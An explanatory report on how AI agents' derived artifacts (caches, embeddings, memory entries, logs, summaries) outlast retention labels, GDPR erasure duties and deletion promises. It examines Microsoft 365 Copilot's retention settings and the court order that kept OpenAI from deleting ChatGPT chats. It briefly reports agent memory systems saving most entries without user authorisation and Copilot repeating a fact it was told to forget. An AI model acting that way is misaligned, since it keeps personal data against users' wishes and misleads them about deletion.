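# How AI agents' caches, memory and derived artifacts break retention labels and deletion promises

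## Deletion promises and the copies an agent makes

Most organisations have rules for deleting the records they keep, and many have made promises about it. For example, an employer tells its staff that it deletes grievance files after three years, or a chat service tells its users that a deleted conversation will be gone within weeks. Both promises assume that the organisation knows where a record is, and that once it deletes the record there and in the back-ups, the contents are gone too.

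AI agents make that assumption unsafe. An agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, reading files, running searches and calling other software. It makes copies as it works. Text from a file goes into the model's input, and other software may index the text for later searches. The agent may also write a summary, save a fact for next time and log what it did. The file, email or message that the agent received is the *source*, and anything the agent or its software makes from it is a *derived artifact*. Deleting the source usually leaves the derived artifacts in place.

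### Schedules, holds and erasure requests

A *retention schedule* is an organisation's list of record types, how long it keeps each one and what happens to it afterwards. The organisation writes the schedule, although statutes fix some of the periods, and it binds staff and, through contracts, the suppliers that store the organisation's records. A typical row might read "grievance files: three years after closure, then delete". Software can apply a rule like this once it has a start date, a period and an action. A *retention label* attaches these to one item as a machine-readable tag, while a *retention policy* applies the same kind of rule to a whole location, such as all mailboxes. Microsoft 365 offers both. A background job checks the dates and deletes whatever has expired.

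A *legal hold* suspends the deletion job. It requires an organisation involved in a dispute to preserve material relevant to litigation or an investigation, and to stop its suppliers from deleting that material. In software, a hold is usually a flag on an item or a saved search by person, date range and keyword, which the deletion job must check before it removes anything. The hold has no expiry date, and the ordinary schedule resumes when the lawyers release it.

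The *right to erasure* lets people ask for data about them to be deleted. In the European Union it applies to every "controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A request can come at any time, so a retention label can't schedule the deletion in advance. Someone has to search each system for the person's name, email address or account number, decide whether an exception applies, and delete any data that no exception covers.

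To apply the schedule, the software looks for a record type and a date. For the hold, it looks for the people and subject of a dispute, and for the erasure request, one person's identity. A file in a personnel system has all of these, but a one-sentence note in an agent's memory may have none. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, proposes that every event in such a system carry a retention policy, a privacy class and an optional expiry time, and notes that a flat memory entry omits such fields. The scheme has been tried only in a small pilot, so the survey is better evidence that these fields are missing than that adding them solves the problem.

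### What the GDPR requires

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a controller may keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. The article sets no fixed period, so the controller chooses one. When it collects data from people, Article 13(2)(a) requires it to tell them the period, or how it will decide the period, which turns an internal schedule into a promise to outsiders. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance.

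Article 17(1) obliges the controller to erase personal data "without undue delay" where one of six grounds applies:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected them;
- the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal ground;
- the person objects, and the objection succeeds or concerns direct marketing;
- the processing was unlawful;
- EU or national law requires erasure;
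- the controller collected the data in offering an online service to a child on the basis of consent.

The ground that data is no longer needed ties erasure to the retention schedule. A controller that has declared three years sufficient will have trouble arguing in the fourth year that it still needs the data. The wording also gives the controller a duty to erase alongside the person's right to erasure, which suggests that the controller should erase an expired record even if nobody asks. If someone does ask, the controller has one month under Article 12(3) to report what it has done, with two more months for complex cases.

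Under Article 17(3), the right to erasure does not apply where the controller needs the data for one of five purposes. Three are freedom of expression, public health, and archiving or research. The other two can cover legal holds. Article 17(3)(b) covers processing required by a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member state law, so a preservation order from an American court does not obviously qualify. Article 17(3)(e) covers the "establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims" and has no such territorial limit. Both apply only "to the extent that" the processing is necessary, so a lawsuit about one contract does not justify keeping everything. National law can restrict the right further. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, points to restrictions in Section 60 of the Irish Data Protection Act 2018. Individuals can also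 require a controller to keep data it no longer needs, under Article 18(1)(c), if they need the data for a legal claim. The controller may then store the data but do little else with it.

Article 19 requires a controller that erases data to notify each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It does not require the controller to check that the recipient acted on the notice. If the controller has made the data public, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants them to erase "any links to, or copy or replication of" the data.

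An agent's artifacts fit this scheme awkwardly. If an employer runs the agent on its own systems, the cache and the memory store are further copies held by the same controller, not by a recipient, so Article 19 does not apply to them. Article 17(1) covers "personal data concerning him or her" and does not mention files or documents, so on its plain wording a summary that names an employee falls under the same duty as the file behind it. If an outside company runs the agent on the employer's behalf, that company is normally a "processor". Article 28(3) requires a contract under which the processor helps with erasure requests and, when the service ends, deletes or returns the data and deletes existing copies, but an agent's working copies accumulate long before then. Artifacts such as embeddings are harder cases, because whether they count as personal data depends on whether anyone can still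 link the numbers to a person.

Controllers were struggling with copies before agents arrived. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the European Data Protection Board, draws on investigations by 32 European data protection authorities during 2025, in which 764 controllers answered a common questionnaire. The authorities rated overall compliance "average" and listed seven recurring problems, including setting retention periods, deleting from back-ups, and weak anonymisation in place of deletion. None of the seven concerns AI agents. The rating is rough, because each authority chose its own respondents and many of the answers are self-reported. The list of problems deserves more weight, because it includes back-ups, which are about the simplest copies an organisation can have. The organisation knows that they exist and roughly what is in them. *Delete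 and Disclose*, a summary of the findings by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that controllers, particularly smaller ones, often apply the longest retention period to all their activities without assessing each.

EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR, and talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have settled theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes changes including pseudonymisation, research and the handling of excessive requests. The change on excessive requests could affect how controllers treat some erasure requests, but the article doesn't mention rewriting Article 17 or Article 19, and the existing text applies for now.

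### Where the copies end up

A fact that a user wants forgotten may be in raw logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, traces of earlier searches, memories shared by several agents, and stored procedures that an agent distilled from past tasks. Ding and colleagues, who list these places, argue that developers treat deletion as one operation when it has to cover all of them.

Caches are the least visible copies. A language model has to process its whole input before it answers, and a provider can save the processed form of a long prompt so that the next request costs less. Search software can also save results and page contents. Many cache entries last only briefly, but engineers choose their lifetime for speed and cost, without consulting a retention schedule.

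An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image so that software can find similar items. Software typically cuts a file into passages, computes an embedding for each and stores the embeddings in a *vector database*, which returns the entries closest to a query. The database often stores the passages too, so it holds a second copy of the file in pieces.

*Agent memory* is information kept outside the model and brought back into its prompts in later sessions. Users often don't know that an entry exists, so they are unlikely to ask for its removal. The survey reports an audit by Dash and colleagues (2026), who examined 2,050 entries from real persistent memories and found that the system had created 96 per cent of them silently, without the user's authorisation.

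Logs record prompts, the agent's calls to other software and the results. Developers need them to find faults and auditors need them to establish what an agent did, so there are good reasons to keep complete logs for a long time. Generated documents are the most ordinary copies and perhaps the hardest to trace. A summary saved to a shared folder looks like any other document, and colleagues can forward it or give it to another agent as a source.

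Data can also survive in model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Reading a file during a task does not change the weights. The file's contents reach them only if someone later uses the file, or a log of the session, for training. Removing data from weights is a separate research field called machine unlearning, and its methods do not remove data from a cache or a memory store.

Researchers have worked less on removing information than on storing and recalling it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 66 with forgetting it. They coded the works themselves and describe the corpus as a scoped map, so the figures are a guide to research effort but only weak evidence about commercial products.

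### A grievance file

In this invented example, an employer closes a grievance file on 1 March 2023, and the file's retention label requires its deletion three years later. On 10 February 2026, nineteen days before the deletion date, a manager gives an AI agent a task, and the agent reads the file to do it. The agent and its software write four derived artifacts.

| Derived artifact | What it holds | Where it is | What the deletion job lacks |
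|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A page on the complaint and its outcome | A shared folder | A label: the document is new |
| Embedding | Numbers representing the file's text | A vector database | The closing date |
| Memory entry | One sentence about the dispute | The agent's memory store | A record type and a date |
| Log line | The time, the file name and an extract | A logging system | Any link to the employer's schedule |

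On 1 March 2026 the deletion job finds the expired label and removes the file, but the four artifacts remain. If a manager asks about the employee in April, the agent may answer from the memory entry or the summary. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the employer's compliance report will show that the deletion was completed on time. But if the artifacts identify the employee, the employer still holds personal data that is no longer necessary under its own schedule, and it can hardly demonstrate compliance for copies it does not know about.

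Giving each artifact a new three-year label would make things worse, because the label would run from 10 February 2026 and keep the contents until 2029. Copying the file's date to the artifact works here, but a summary of two files with different dates would have two possible dates.

Erasure requests have the same problem. Suppose the employee asks in April for everything about her to be deleted. A search for her name will find the summary if the summary names her, but it will miss the embedding, which contains no words, and a memory entry that mentions only "the warehouse complaint".

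Under a legal hold, the error can instead be deleting a record too soon. If the employee had sued in January 2026 and the employer had put a hold on the file, the file would survive past 1 March, as it should. But a logging system set to discard lines after thirty days would still drop the log line on 12 March, and that line might be the only evidence that an agent had read the file.

### Three meanings of "deleted"

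A delete button may do less than the person pressing it expects. In the weakest form of deletion, the item is only *hidden from the user*, which means it disappears from the screen but the system can still read it. Ding and colleagues describe an experimental interface by Huang and colleagues (2023) in which users delete memories shown as objects on a display. Deleting a memory removes the visible object but not the summaries and embeddings derived from it.

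A stronger result is that the item is *absent from query results*. Databases often achieve this by *soft deletion*, which marks an item as deleted so that queries skip it but leaves its data in storage. Some agent memories don't achieve even this. They imitate human forgetting by gradually reducing the weight of old entries, but the right query can still retrieve them.

The strongest result is that the item is *unrecoverable from storage*. The public draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The level of effort matters because a forensic laboratory may be able to recover data that an office worker cannot. The final version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced guidance from 2014. Its keywords include cryptographic erase, which makes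 encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key.

The GDPR requires erasure but doesn't define it, which leaves controllers a lot of room in how they handle back-ups. McCann FitzGerald report that many controllers rely on automatic overwriting to clear them. A record can then be absent from query results on the day of the request but recoverable until the next overwrite. The EDPB lists the meaning of "without undue delay" for back-ups among the points on which further guidance may be needed. Controllers can also anonymise a record and keep it, because Article 5(1)(e) only limits how long they may keep data that identify people. However, the authorities found that some controllers used techniques too weak to anonymise the data.

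Whichever meaning of deletion an organisation uses, it applies to one copy at a time. Even if the employer in the grievance example sanitized the disk that held the file so thoroughly that no laboratory could recover any of it, a search of the shared folder would still return the summary.

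## Retention labels in Microsoft 365 and Copilot

Microsoft 365 is a favourable place to look for a deletion date that follows a file's contents. Microsoft runs the file storage, the mailboxes and the retention software, and it also makes Copilot, the AI assistant that reads the files and writes new text from them. It could, in principle, pass a date from a file to everything Copilot makes from that file, without an employer having to get products from several suppliers to work together.

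### What a label does

Administrators set retention rules in Purview, Microsoft's collection of compliance tools. A retention label can go on a folder, a document or an email. An item can have only one retention label at a time, although several retention policies can apply to it at once. Staff can apply a label by hand, or Purview can apply one automatically to items that contain certain keywords or types of sensitive information. A document library can also have a default label for its files.

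A label or policy can retain items for a set period, delete them when it ends, or do both in turn. The period can start when someone creates the item or, for files, when someone last modifies it. With a label, it can also start when the item is labelled or when an event occurs, such as an employee's departure. The grievance file from the earlier example needs a label with an event-based start, because its three years run from the closure of the case. Microsoft's *Common settings for retention policies and retention label policies* defines a year as always 365 days, so a three-year period that starts on 1 March 2023 ends on 28 February 2026, a day before the anniversary.

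People can usually still edit or delete a retained item, and Purview keeps a copy where most of them can't see it. It keeps copies of files from SharePoint (shared storage) and OneDrive (personal storage) in the Preservation Hold library, and copies of email in the Recoverable Items folder. Labels that mark an item as a formal record are stricter and can stop people from editing or deleting it.

When the retention period ends, a policy can delete the item or do nothing. A label can also replace itself with another label, start a custom workflow, or send the item to a reviewer before deletion. If the item is reviewed, Purview can keep proof of its deletion for up to seven years. This would help an employer that must demonstrate GDPR compliance, although the proof covers only the labelled item.

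When someone moves a file within the organisation's Microsoft 365 account, its retention label moves with it, but a retention policy's settings stay with the original location. The label is lost if the file leaves Microsoft 365.

### When settings conflict

An email can be under two policies, a label and a legal hold at once, all with different dates. Microsoft works out separately how long an item must stay and when to delete it. It applies four rules in order and stops as soon as one settles the matter:

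1. Retention wins over deletion. If a policy deletes an email after three years and a label retains it for five, the email stays for five years and then goes.
2. The longest retention period wins. A document under one policy that retains it for five years and another that retains it for ten stays for ten.
3. Explicit deletion settings win over implicit ones. If two policies would delete a document after five and ten years and its label would delete it after seven, it goes after seven. Where there are only policies, one aimed at particular users or sites beats one that covers the whole organisation.
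4. The shortest deletion period wins. If two equally specific policies would delete a document after seven and ten years, it goes after seven.

The second rule depends on when each period ends, so the longer period does not always prevail. For example, a five-year period that restarts with each edit can end later than a seven-year period that runs from the file's creation.

In one of Microsoft's examples, one policy deletes an item after five years, a second retains it for three years and then deletes it, and a label retains it for seven years without deleting it. The item is therefore kept for seven years and then deleted, which is two years later than under the first policy alone and four years later than under the second.

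Legal holds take precedence over all four rules. According to Microsoft's retention flowchart, an item under an eDiscovery hold is always kept, regardless of labels and policies. eDiscovery is Microsoft's set of tools for finding and preserving evidence.

Because of the order in which the rules apply, a label is much more reliable for keeping items than for deleting them. Another policy can't normally shorten an item's retention period, but any policy or hold that retains the item can postpone its deletion. An employer that promises to delete grievance files after three years therefore has to check every other setting that covers the same site. An administrator who adds a ten-year retention policy to all sites may break that promise without opening the personnel files.

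An exception called priority cleanup can delete items despite retention settings and holds, though not items marked as records. One use Microsoft suggests is deleting Teams meeting recordings and transcripts, which Copilot's meeting recap feature produces regularly. A general policy may keep these for years, although they typically have little business value after one to three months. Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) describes the version for SharePoint and OneDrive as a preview, in which overriding a hold requires a simulation and a second administrator's approval. An administrator has to set up priority cleanup and write a query that finds the right items.

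Purview can also keep content after a user deletes it. Another preview feature attaches an invisible label to content deleted by employees whom the organisation's monitoring has identified as an elevated risk, and the label keeps that content for 120 days.

### Where a Copilot exchange goes

Suppose the manager in the grievance example asked Copilot in a chat on 10 February 2026 to summarise the labelled file. Microsoft keeps a copy of the prompt and the response in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Users and administrators are not meant to open the folder directly, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery. The summary of the employee's complaint is now in the manager's mailbox, so a search for the file on the personnel site will not find the summary.

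A file's retention label has no effect on Copilot's summary of the file. Microsoft lists Copilot and other AI apps among the services that support retention policies but not retention labels. The policy for the "Microsoft Copilot experiences" location governs the summary, and it applies by user. If a manager gets a summary of a grievance file and an answer about the canteen menu on the same day, both will expire on the same day.

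Copilot originally shared a retention policy location with Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, so both had the same retention period. Microsoft separated them because organisations often want different periods, such as 90 days for Teams chats and 30 for Copilot exchanges, but many older policies continued to cover both. *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave notice on 28 September that it would remove Copilot from these older policies in late October. Organisations that still depend on one need to create a new policy for Copilot. Without it, they will have no policy to enforce their promise to delete Copilot exchanges on schedule.

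Retention policies could miss Copilot exchanges even when administrators chose the right location. Microsoft's *Data Lifecycle Management* (2026), a notice from June, acknowledges that the policies "did not consistently cover" exchanges across all Copilot apps and extends them to every supported app. The employer's policy might therefore not have covered the manager's exchange in February, depending on the app. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*, an undated training unit, instead places Copilot's responses in Outlook under the email policy and its exchanges in Teams under the Teams policy. The June notice has probably superseded that division, but an administrator who learned the rules from the training unit could reasonably look in the wrong place.

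Copilot can also leave copies outside the chat. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, by the Microsoft blogger davidrobbins (2026), explains where several types of Copilot data are stored and which retention policy applies to them. Microsoft also lists uploaded files and the files that Copilot links to in its answers.

| Copy | Where it is | What sets its deletion date |
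|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | A hidden folder in the user's mailbox | The policy for Copilot experiences |
| File uploaded to a chat | The user's OneDrive | The OneDrive policy |
| Copilot Page, an editable document made from a chat | A SharePoint container belonging to the user | The SharePoint policy |
| Notes by the Facilitator agent in a Teams meeting | The OneDrive of the person who started the agent | The OneDrive policy |
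| Saved memory | A hidden folder among the mailbox contacts | Nothing: it stayed until someone deleted it (May 2026) |
| Version of a file that Copilot linked to | The Preservation Hold library | An automatic label, if the organisation uses one |

The separate locations affect legal holds too. A hold on the manager's mailbox preserves the prompt and the response, but davidrobbins warns that the hold does not cover the container that stores the manager's Copilot Pages. The lawyers have to add that container to the hold by its own address.

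The last row of the table shows how asking Copilot a question can cause a file to be kept longer. When Copilot links to a source file, Microsoft treats the link as an attachment. An organisation can have Purview label such files automatically, and Purview then keeps the version that Copilot used, even if someone edits or deletes the original. If the automatic label has a longer retention period than the file's own label, the employer still has a full copy of a grievance file that it believes it has deleted.

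### How long final removal takes

Closing a chat window only hides the exchange. Copilot messages disappear from the app when the user deletes the chat, if the app allows it, or when someone requests deletion of the user's whole Copilot history. The compliance copy then moves to SubstrateHolds, a second hidden folder in the mailbox, where eDiscovery can still find it.

According to Microsoft, a background job that checks for expired messages typically takes one to seven days to run. An expired message then moves to the SubstrateHolds folder, where it stays for at least one day. The job permanently deletes it on its next run, typically another one to seven days later. These times add up to between three and fifteen days from the end of the retention period to permanent deletion.

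In the following timeline, the employer's policy retains Copilot exchanges for 30 days and then deletes them. The dates for the exchange of 10 February 2026 are calculated from Microsoft's figures.

| Step | Manager leaves the chat alone | Manager deletes the chat on 20 February |
|---|---|---|
| Copy enters the hidden mailbox folder | 10 February | 10 February |
| Copy enters SubstrateHolds | 13 to 19 March | 20 February |
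| 30-day period ends | 12 March | 12 March |
| Permanent deletion | 15 to 27 March | 13 to 19 March |

(Microsoft's own 30-day example can be read as adding one more day to the last date on the right.)

The manager's deletion brings final removal forward by two to eight days. Someone who pressed delete on 20 February and saw the chat disappear would probably not expect an investigator to be able to read it three weeks later. Microsoft warns administrators that the messages people see in an AI app are "not an accurate reflection" of what Purview has kept or deleted. A user may also still see an expired message for a short time after the job removes it, because the instruction has to pass through Copilot's servers to the app.

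Under a delete-only policy, the copy would have no retention period to wait out. It would stay in SubstrateHolds for at least a day after the manager's deletion, and the job's next run, between 22 and 28 February, would remove it. An administrator's setting therefore determines whether deletion takes about a week or about a month.

Administrators can set Purview to delete Copilot exchanges after as little as one day, but Microsoft says permanent deletion could take 16 days: one for the retention period, up to seven for the first run of the deletion job, one in the SubstrateHolds folder and up to seven for the second run. These times are typical, not guaranteed. Another retention policy for the same location, or a hold on the mailbox, suspends permanent deletion for as long as it lasts. After an employee leaves, Purview keeps retained messages in an inactive mailbox, where eDiscovery can still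 search them.

For the grievance file, the more serious problem is that the file and Copilot's summary of it have independent retention periods. The file's label expires on 28 February, and under the 30-day policy the summary can last until 27 March, a fairly small overrun. If the employer kept Copilot exchanges for a year, an ordinary choice for business records, the summary would remain until some time between 13 and 25 February 2027, almost a year after the employer's own schedule required the contents to be deleted.

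Microsoft also uses "permanently deleted" in a weaker sense than the phrase suggests. It describes a permanently deleted message as one that eDiscovery searches no longer return, which does not establish that nobody could recover the data from storage.

Purview can apply the same kind of policy to other companies' assistants, including ChatGPT and Google Gemini, if the organisation sets up software to capture the conversations. The mailbox then holds a copy of each captured conversation. Copilot is the only assistant for which Microsoft describes how a deletion passes from the mailbox to the app, so when a copy from another assistant expires in Purview, the original may remain on the other company's servers.

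### Notebooks that users could not delete

Copilot Notebooks are workspaces where users collect chats, files and notes on a subject. In organisations with Purview retention policies, users could not delete notebooks. Microsoft's *Fix for notebook deletion issues in environments with data lifecycle policies* attributes this "long-standing issue" to policy conflicts. The fix was due to reach commercial customers worldwide between late June and early July 2026, and US government customers by mid-July.

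Under Microsoft's first rule, retention should suspend permanent deletion but still let users remove an item from view. With notebooks, the retention policy blocked users from doing even that. The fix lets users delete notebooks while existing retention policies stay in force, so an organisation may still keep the contents after the notebook disappears.

Microsoft also recommends that administrators review any storage locations they excluded from their policies and consider restoring them. Some organisations had evidently worked around the fault by excluding the storage from retention. This would have made the notebooks deletable, but it also removed the policy's scheduled deletion and preservation. The fix does not restore either for an organisation that forgot to reverse the exclusion.

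In October, *Information security and compliance* listed notebooks and Copilot Pages under the SharePoint retention location, but said notebooks still had no recycle bin for users. Microsoft plans to add one. Until then, restoring a deleted notebook means restoring its storage container.

### Whether a summary inherits the label

Microsoft 365 has a second kind of label, the sensitivity label, which classifies an item (as confidential, for example) and can encrypt it. According to Microsoft, content that Copilot creates from labelled items does inherit a sensitivity label, automatically receiving the one with the highest priority and its protection settings. If the grievance file is confidential and a staff handbook is marked for general use, a document that Copilot writes from both will be confidential. However, "Information security and compliance" reports that Copilot Pages can carry sensitivity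 labels but Copilot Notebooks cannot.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify whether a document that Copilot writes from a labelled file inherits the file's retention label. Retention labels don't work on responses that stay in the chat, but a user can save a summary as a new document. That document probably doesn't inherit the label, because none of the labelling methods that Microsoft lists uses the source file's label. Those methods are labelling by a person, an automatic policy, a document-processing model, an Outlook rule, a workflow or a default setting for the location.

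A summary can get the right label by coincidence. If the manager saves it in the personnel library, it receives whatever default label the library has, and an automatic policy that searches for the word "grievance" may label it if it is saved elsewhere. Even with the right label, the date may be wrong, because a label whose retention period runs from creation would restart the three years, as in the earlier example.

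Sensitivity labels are easier to inherit than retention labels because administrators rank them, so Copilot can always choose the highest. Administrators can't rank retention labels. If one source must be deleted this year and another must be kept until 2030, neither label is stricter overall, because one requires deletion and the other preservation. Microsoft's four rules resolve such conflicts only between settings on a single item. A later section covers proposals for retention labels that propagate to derived artifacts.

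Copilot already ties one kind of derived artifact to its source. Communication memory, which Microsoft announced in August 2025 and expects to finish rolling out by the end of 2026, uses a language model to summarise highlights from a user's emails, chats and meetings. According to Microsoft's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), each summary links to its sources and lasts only as long as the source is available. Deleting an email therefore deletes the memory drawn from it, but users can't delete the memory and keep the email. The notice doesn't specify whether an email counts as available when the user has deleted it but a retention policy has kept a hidden copy. Since Microsoft has designed a summary that follows its source, the lack of an equivalent for saved documents looks more like a product choice than a technical impossibility.

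### Copilot's memory of old conversations

Copilot's other memories do not follow their sources in this way. They include facts Copilot saves from conversations, details it infers from chat history, and the user's standing instructions. Microsoft stores them in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, and the feature is on by default.

In May 2026 no Purview retention policy or label applied to these memories. For example, Microsoft says that if an administrator sets Copilot chats to delete after three months, the memories remain after the chats are deleted. Deleting a single chat also does not remove any memory Copilot saved from it. Details inferred from chat history, however, disappear within seven days if the user deletes every chat that contained the information. If a user turns the saved-memory setting off, Copilot stops using the saved memories but does not delete them.

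If Copilot had saved a sentence about the dispute on 10 February, that sentence would have outlasted the file and the chat, remaining until the manager deleted it or an administrator found and removed it. A test described in the section on assistants and memory systems suggests that telling Copilot to forget something is not a dependable substitute for deleting it, because Copilot repeated a fact it had been told to forget.

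The lack of retention settings also let users delete memories that needed to be kept. In May, davidrobbins warned that legal holds did not preserve memories, so a user facing an investigation could delete one and leave nothing for investigators to find. Purview's audit log did not record memory actions, which made it hard even to establish that a memory had existed.

In a roadmap entry of 21 August, Microsoft (2026) listed retention for Copilot memory as in development, with general release planned for September, and described its purpose as preserving old versions of memory items for "security, compliance, and investigation scenarios". *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026) reports that the feature had arrived by 4 October and shows its settings page. In an article dated 26 October, Redmond still describes separate policies for chats and memories as a change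 due late that month. Microsoft often introduces features in stages, so both accounts may be right for different customers.

Under the new policy, when a user edits or deletes a memory, Purview keeps the earlier version for a set period in a mailbox folder that is hidden from the user but searchable by authorised staff. Asböck argues that this helps legal and compliance teams meet record-keeping duties and, in an internal review or a lawsuit, reconstruct how Copilot's memory changed. This is reasonable, because memories influence Copilot's answers, and someone investigating a manager's bad decision may need to know what Copilot had stored when the manager asked it for advice.

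However, the policy does not put active memories on a deletion schedule. The roadmap entry leaves them under Copilot's control, and Asböck confirms that a saved memory remains until the user deletes it. The employer therefore still can't use the policy to make a memory of the grievance expire along with the file. Once the policy is on, when the manager deletes the memory, the old version stays in the mailbox until its retention period ends. An employer subject to the GDPR would need to justify keeping it. An actual legal claim could justify keeping the relevant memories, but the possibility of a future investigation is a weak reason to keep every memory that employees delete.

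## The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A lawsuit can also force a company to keep data about people who have no part in it. For about four and a half months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep most consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted, because newspapers were suing it over copyright.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their AI products and that ChatGPT could reproduce the text. Other publishers joined, including the Daily News, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting. District Judge Sidney Stein presides over the combined cases in Manhattan, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes about evidence. Much of that evidence is in ChatGPT's output logs, OpenAI's records of what users asked and what ChatGPT answered.

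### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the company's normal practice. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The 30-day limit also applies to logs from the API, which businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the court's order also covered chats in ChatGPT's temporary mode, which is meant for conversations users don't want to save.

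The promise had an exception for data that OpenAI must keep "for legal or security reasons", so complying with a court order did not strictly break it. But the exception is in the detailed policy near the end of the page. The opening simply promises permanent removal within 30 days, which is probably what most users remember.

During those 30 days the chat is only soft-deleted. The publishers, filing jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), quote OpenAI telling the court that it keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back". Because of this delay, chats marked for deletion still existed for the court to preserve.

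### The order of 13 May 2025

In American federal courts, the duty to place a legal hold does not depend on a court order. The publishers argue that this duty applied to OpenAI's logs from the day the Times sued. In January 2025 they asked Wang to order OpenAI to keep the logs.

At a conference on 22 January, Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and what legal obstacle prevented it. OpenAI objected to keeping everything, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. The publishers renewed their request in May, with figures suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of chats.

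In her first *Order* (2025), Wang noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep the chats without being told to. She directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, whether a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered only data that OpenAI had not yet deleted. It was two pages long and named no products or countries.

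### Why the court wanted deleted chats

In a letter of 14 May, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that her order required it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses, schools and governments. It also argued that the deleted chats were irrelevant, because it had kept tens of billions of others, and that preserving them was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

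The argument from numbers works only if deleted chats resemble the remaining ones. In a second *Order* (2025), Wang recalled a hypothetical she had posed to OpenAI in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes all the evidence. If enough people did this, the remaining logs would understate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

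Suppose, for illustration, that one chat in 1,000 reproduces an article, and that users delete half of those chats but only a tenth of the rest. The rate among the remaining chats would be about one in 1,800. Keeping billions more of the remaining chats would not correct this underestimate, because users would still have deleted a larger share of the chats that reproduce articles.

Wang denied OpenAI's request on 16 May but left the questions of relevance and proportionality open for a hearing on 27 May. She had therefore ordered preservation before deciding how much the deleted chats mattered. There is a practical case for this sequence, because deletion is irreversible and OpenAI could still delete the chats later if they proved useless.

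OpenAI then took its objection to Stein. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he rejected it on 26 June, finding it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show how many such users there are. The court had already ordered a sampling exercise to investigate the deletions, and OpenAI searched its tables of recent logs for it. The News Plaintiffs describe the results in their 2026 brief, but the public version redacts them, so outsiders can't tell whether Wang's suspicion was right.

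The court answered the privacy objections mainly by limiting access to the data and how long the order would last. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that at the May hearing, Wang repeatedly told OpenAI that the data would not become public and that the order was not permanent. She suggested that OpenAI point worried customers to her statements in the transcript. OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately, let only a small legal and security team access them, and ruled out using them except to meet legal obligations.

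A few ChatGPT users tried to intervene in the case, but the court rejected their requests because they were outsiders to the lawsuit. That left OpenAI to argue for its users' privacy. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but it was also the defendant, and the chats it wanted to delete could have been evidence against it.

### Which customers the hold reached

The table follows OpenAI's account of its own products.

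| Product | Usual deletion | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Within 30 days of the user deleting the chat | Suspended |
| ChatGPT Team | Within 30 days, for deleted or unsaved chats | Suspended |
| API, standard terms | Logs removed after 30 days | Suspended |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Within 30 days of deletion; administrators set how long other chats stay | Not affected |
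| API with zero data retention | Nothing logged | Nothing to preserve |

Wang's order made none of these distinctions. OpenAI reports that she clarified at the May hearing that the order did not apply to Enterprise. The table relies on OpenAI's reading of the order for Edu and zero data retention.

Enterprise and zero-retention customers escaped the order for different reasons. Unlike zero-retention chats, Enterprise chats are stored, but the News Plaintiffs report that OpenAI denied having "possession, custody, or control" of them. That phrase is the usual American test of what a party must hand over. An Enterprise customer is therefore protected from a hold on OpenAI in this case, but a customer that is sued must preserve the chats in its own workspace.

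*Zero data retention* is a contract term under which OpenAI never logs a business's prompts or the model's answers. A hold only stops the deletion of stored data, so it can't preserve prompts and answers that OpenAI never logged. If the customer's own software saves them, though, a hold on the customer can still cover those copies. ChatGPT's consumer subscribers can't get zero data retention, because it requires an amendment to an API contract.

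For everyone else, whether a deletion promise could be kept depended on lawsuits against the provider. Suppose a manager at a small American employer pasted notes on a grievance into ChatGPT Team and deleted the chat on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have removed it by 1 July. Under the order it kept a copy, although the employer had no connection with the newspapers' dispute and the employee named in the notes might never have used ChatGPT. The employer could not release the hold or delete the copy, however carefully it followed its own retention schedule.

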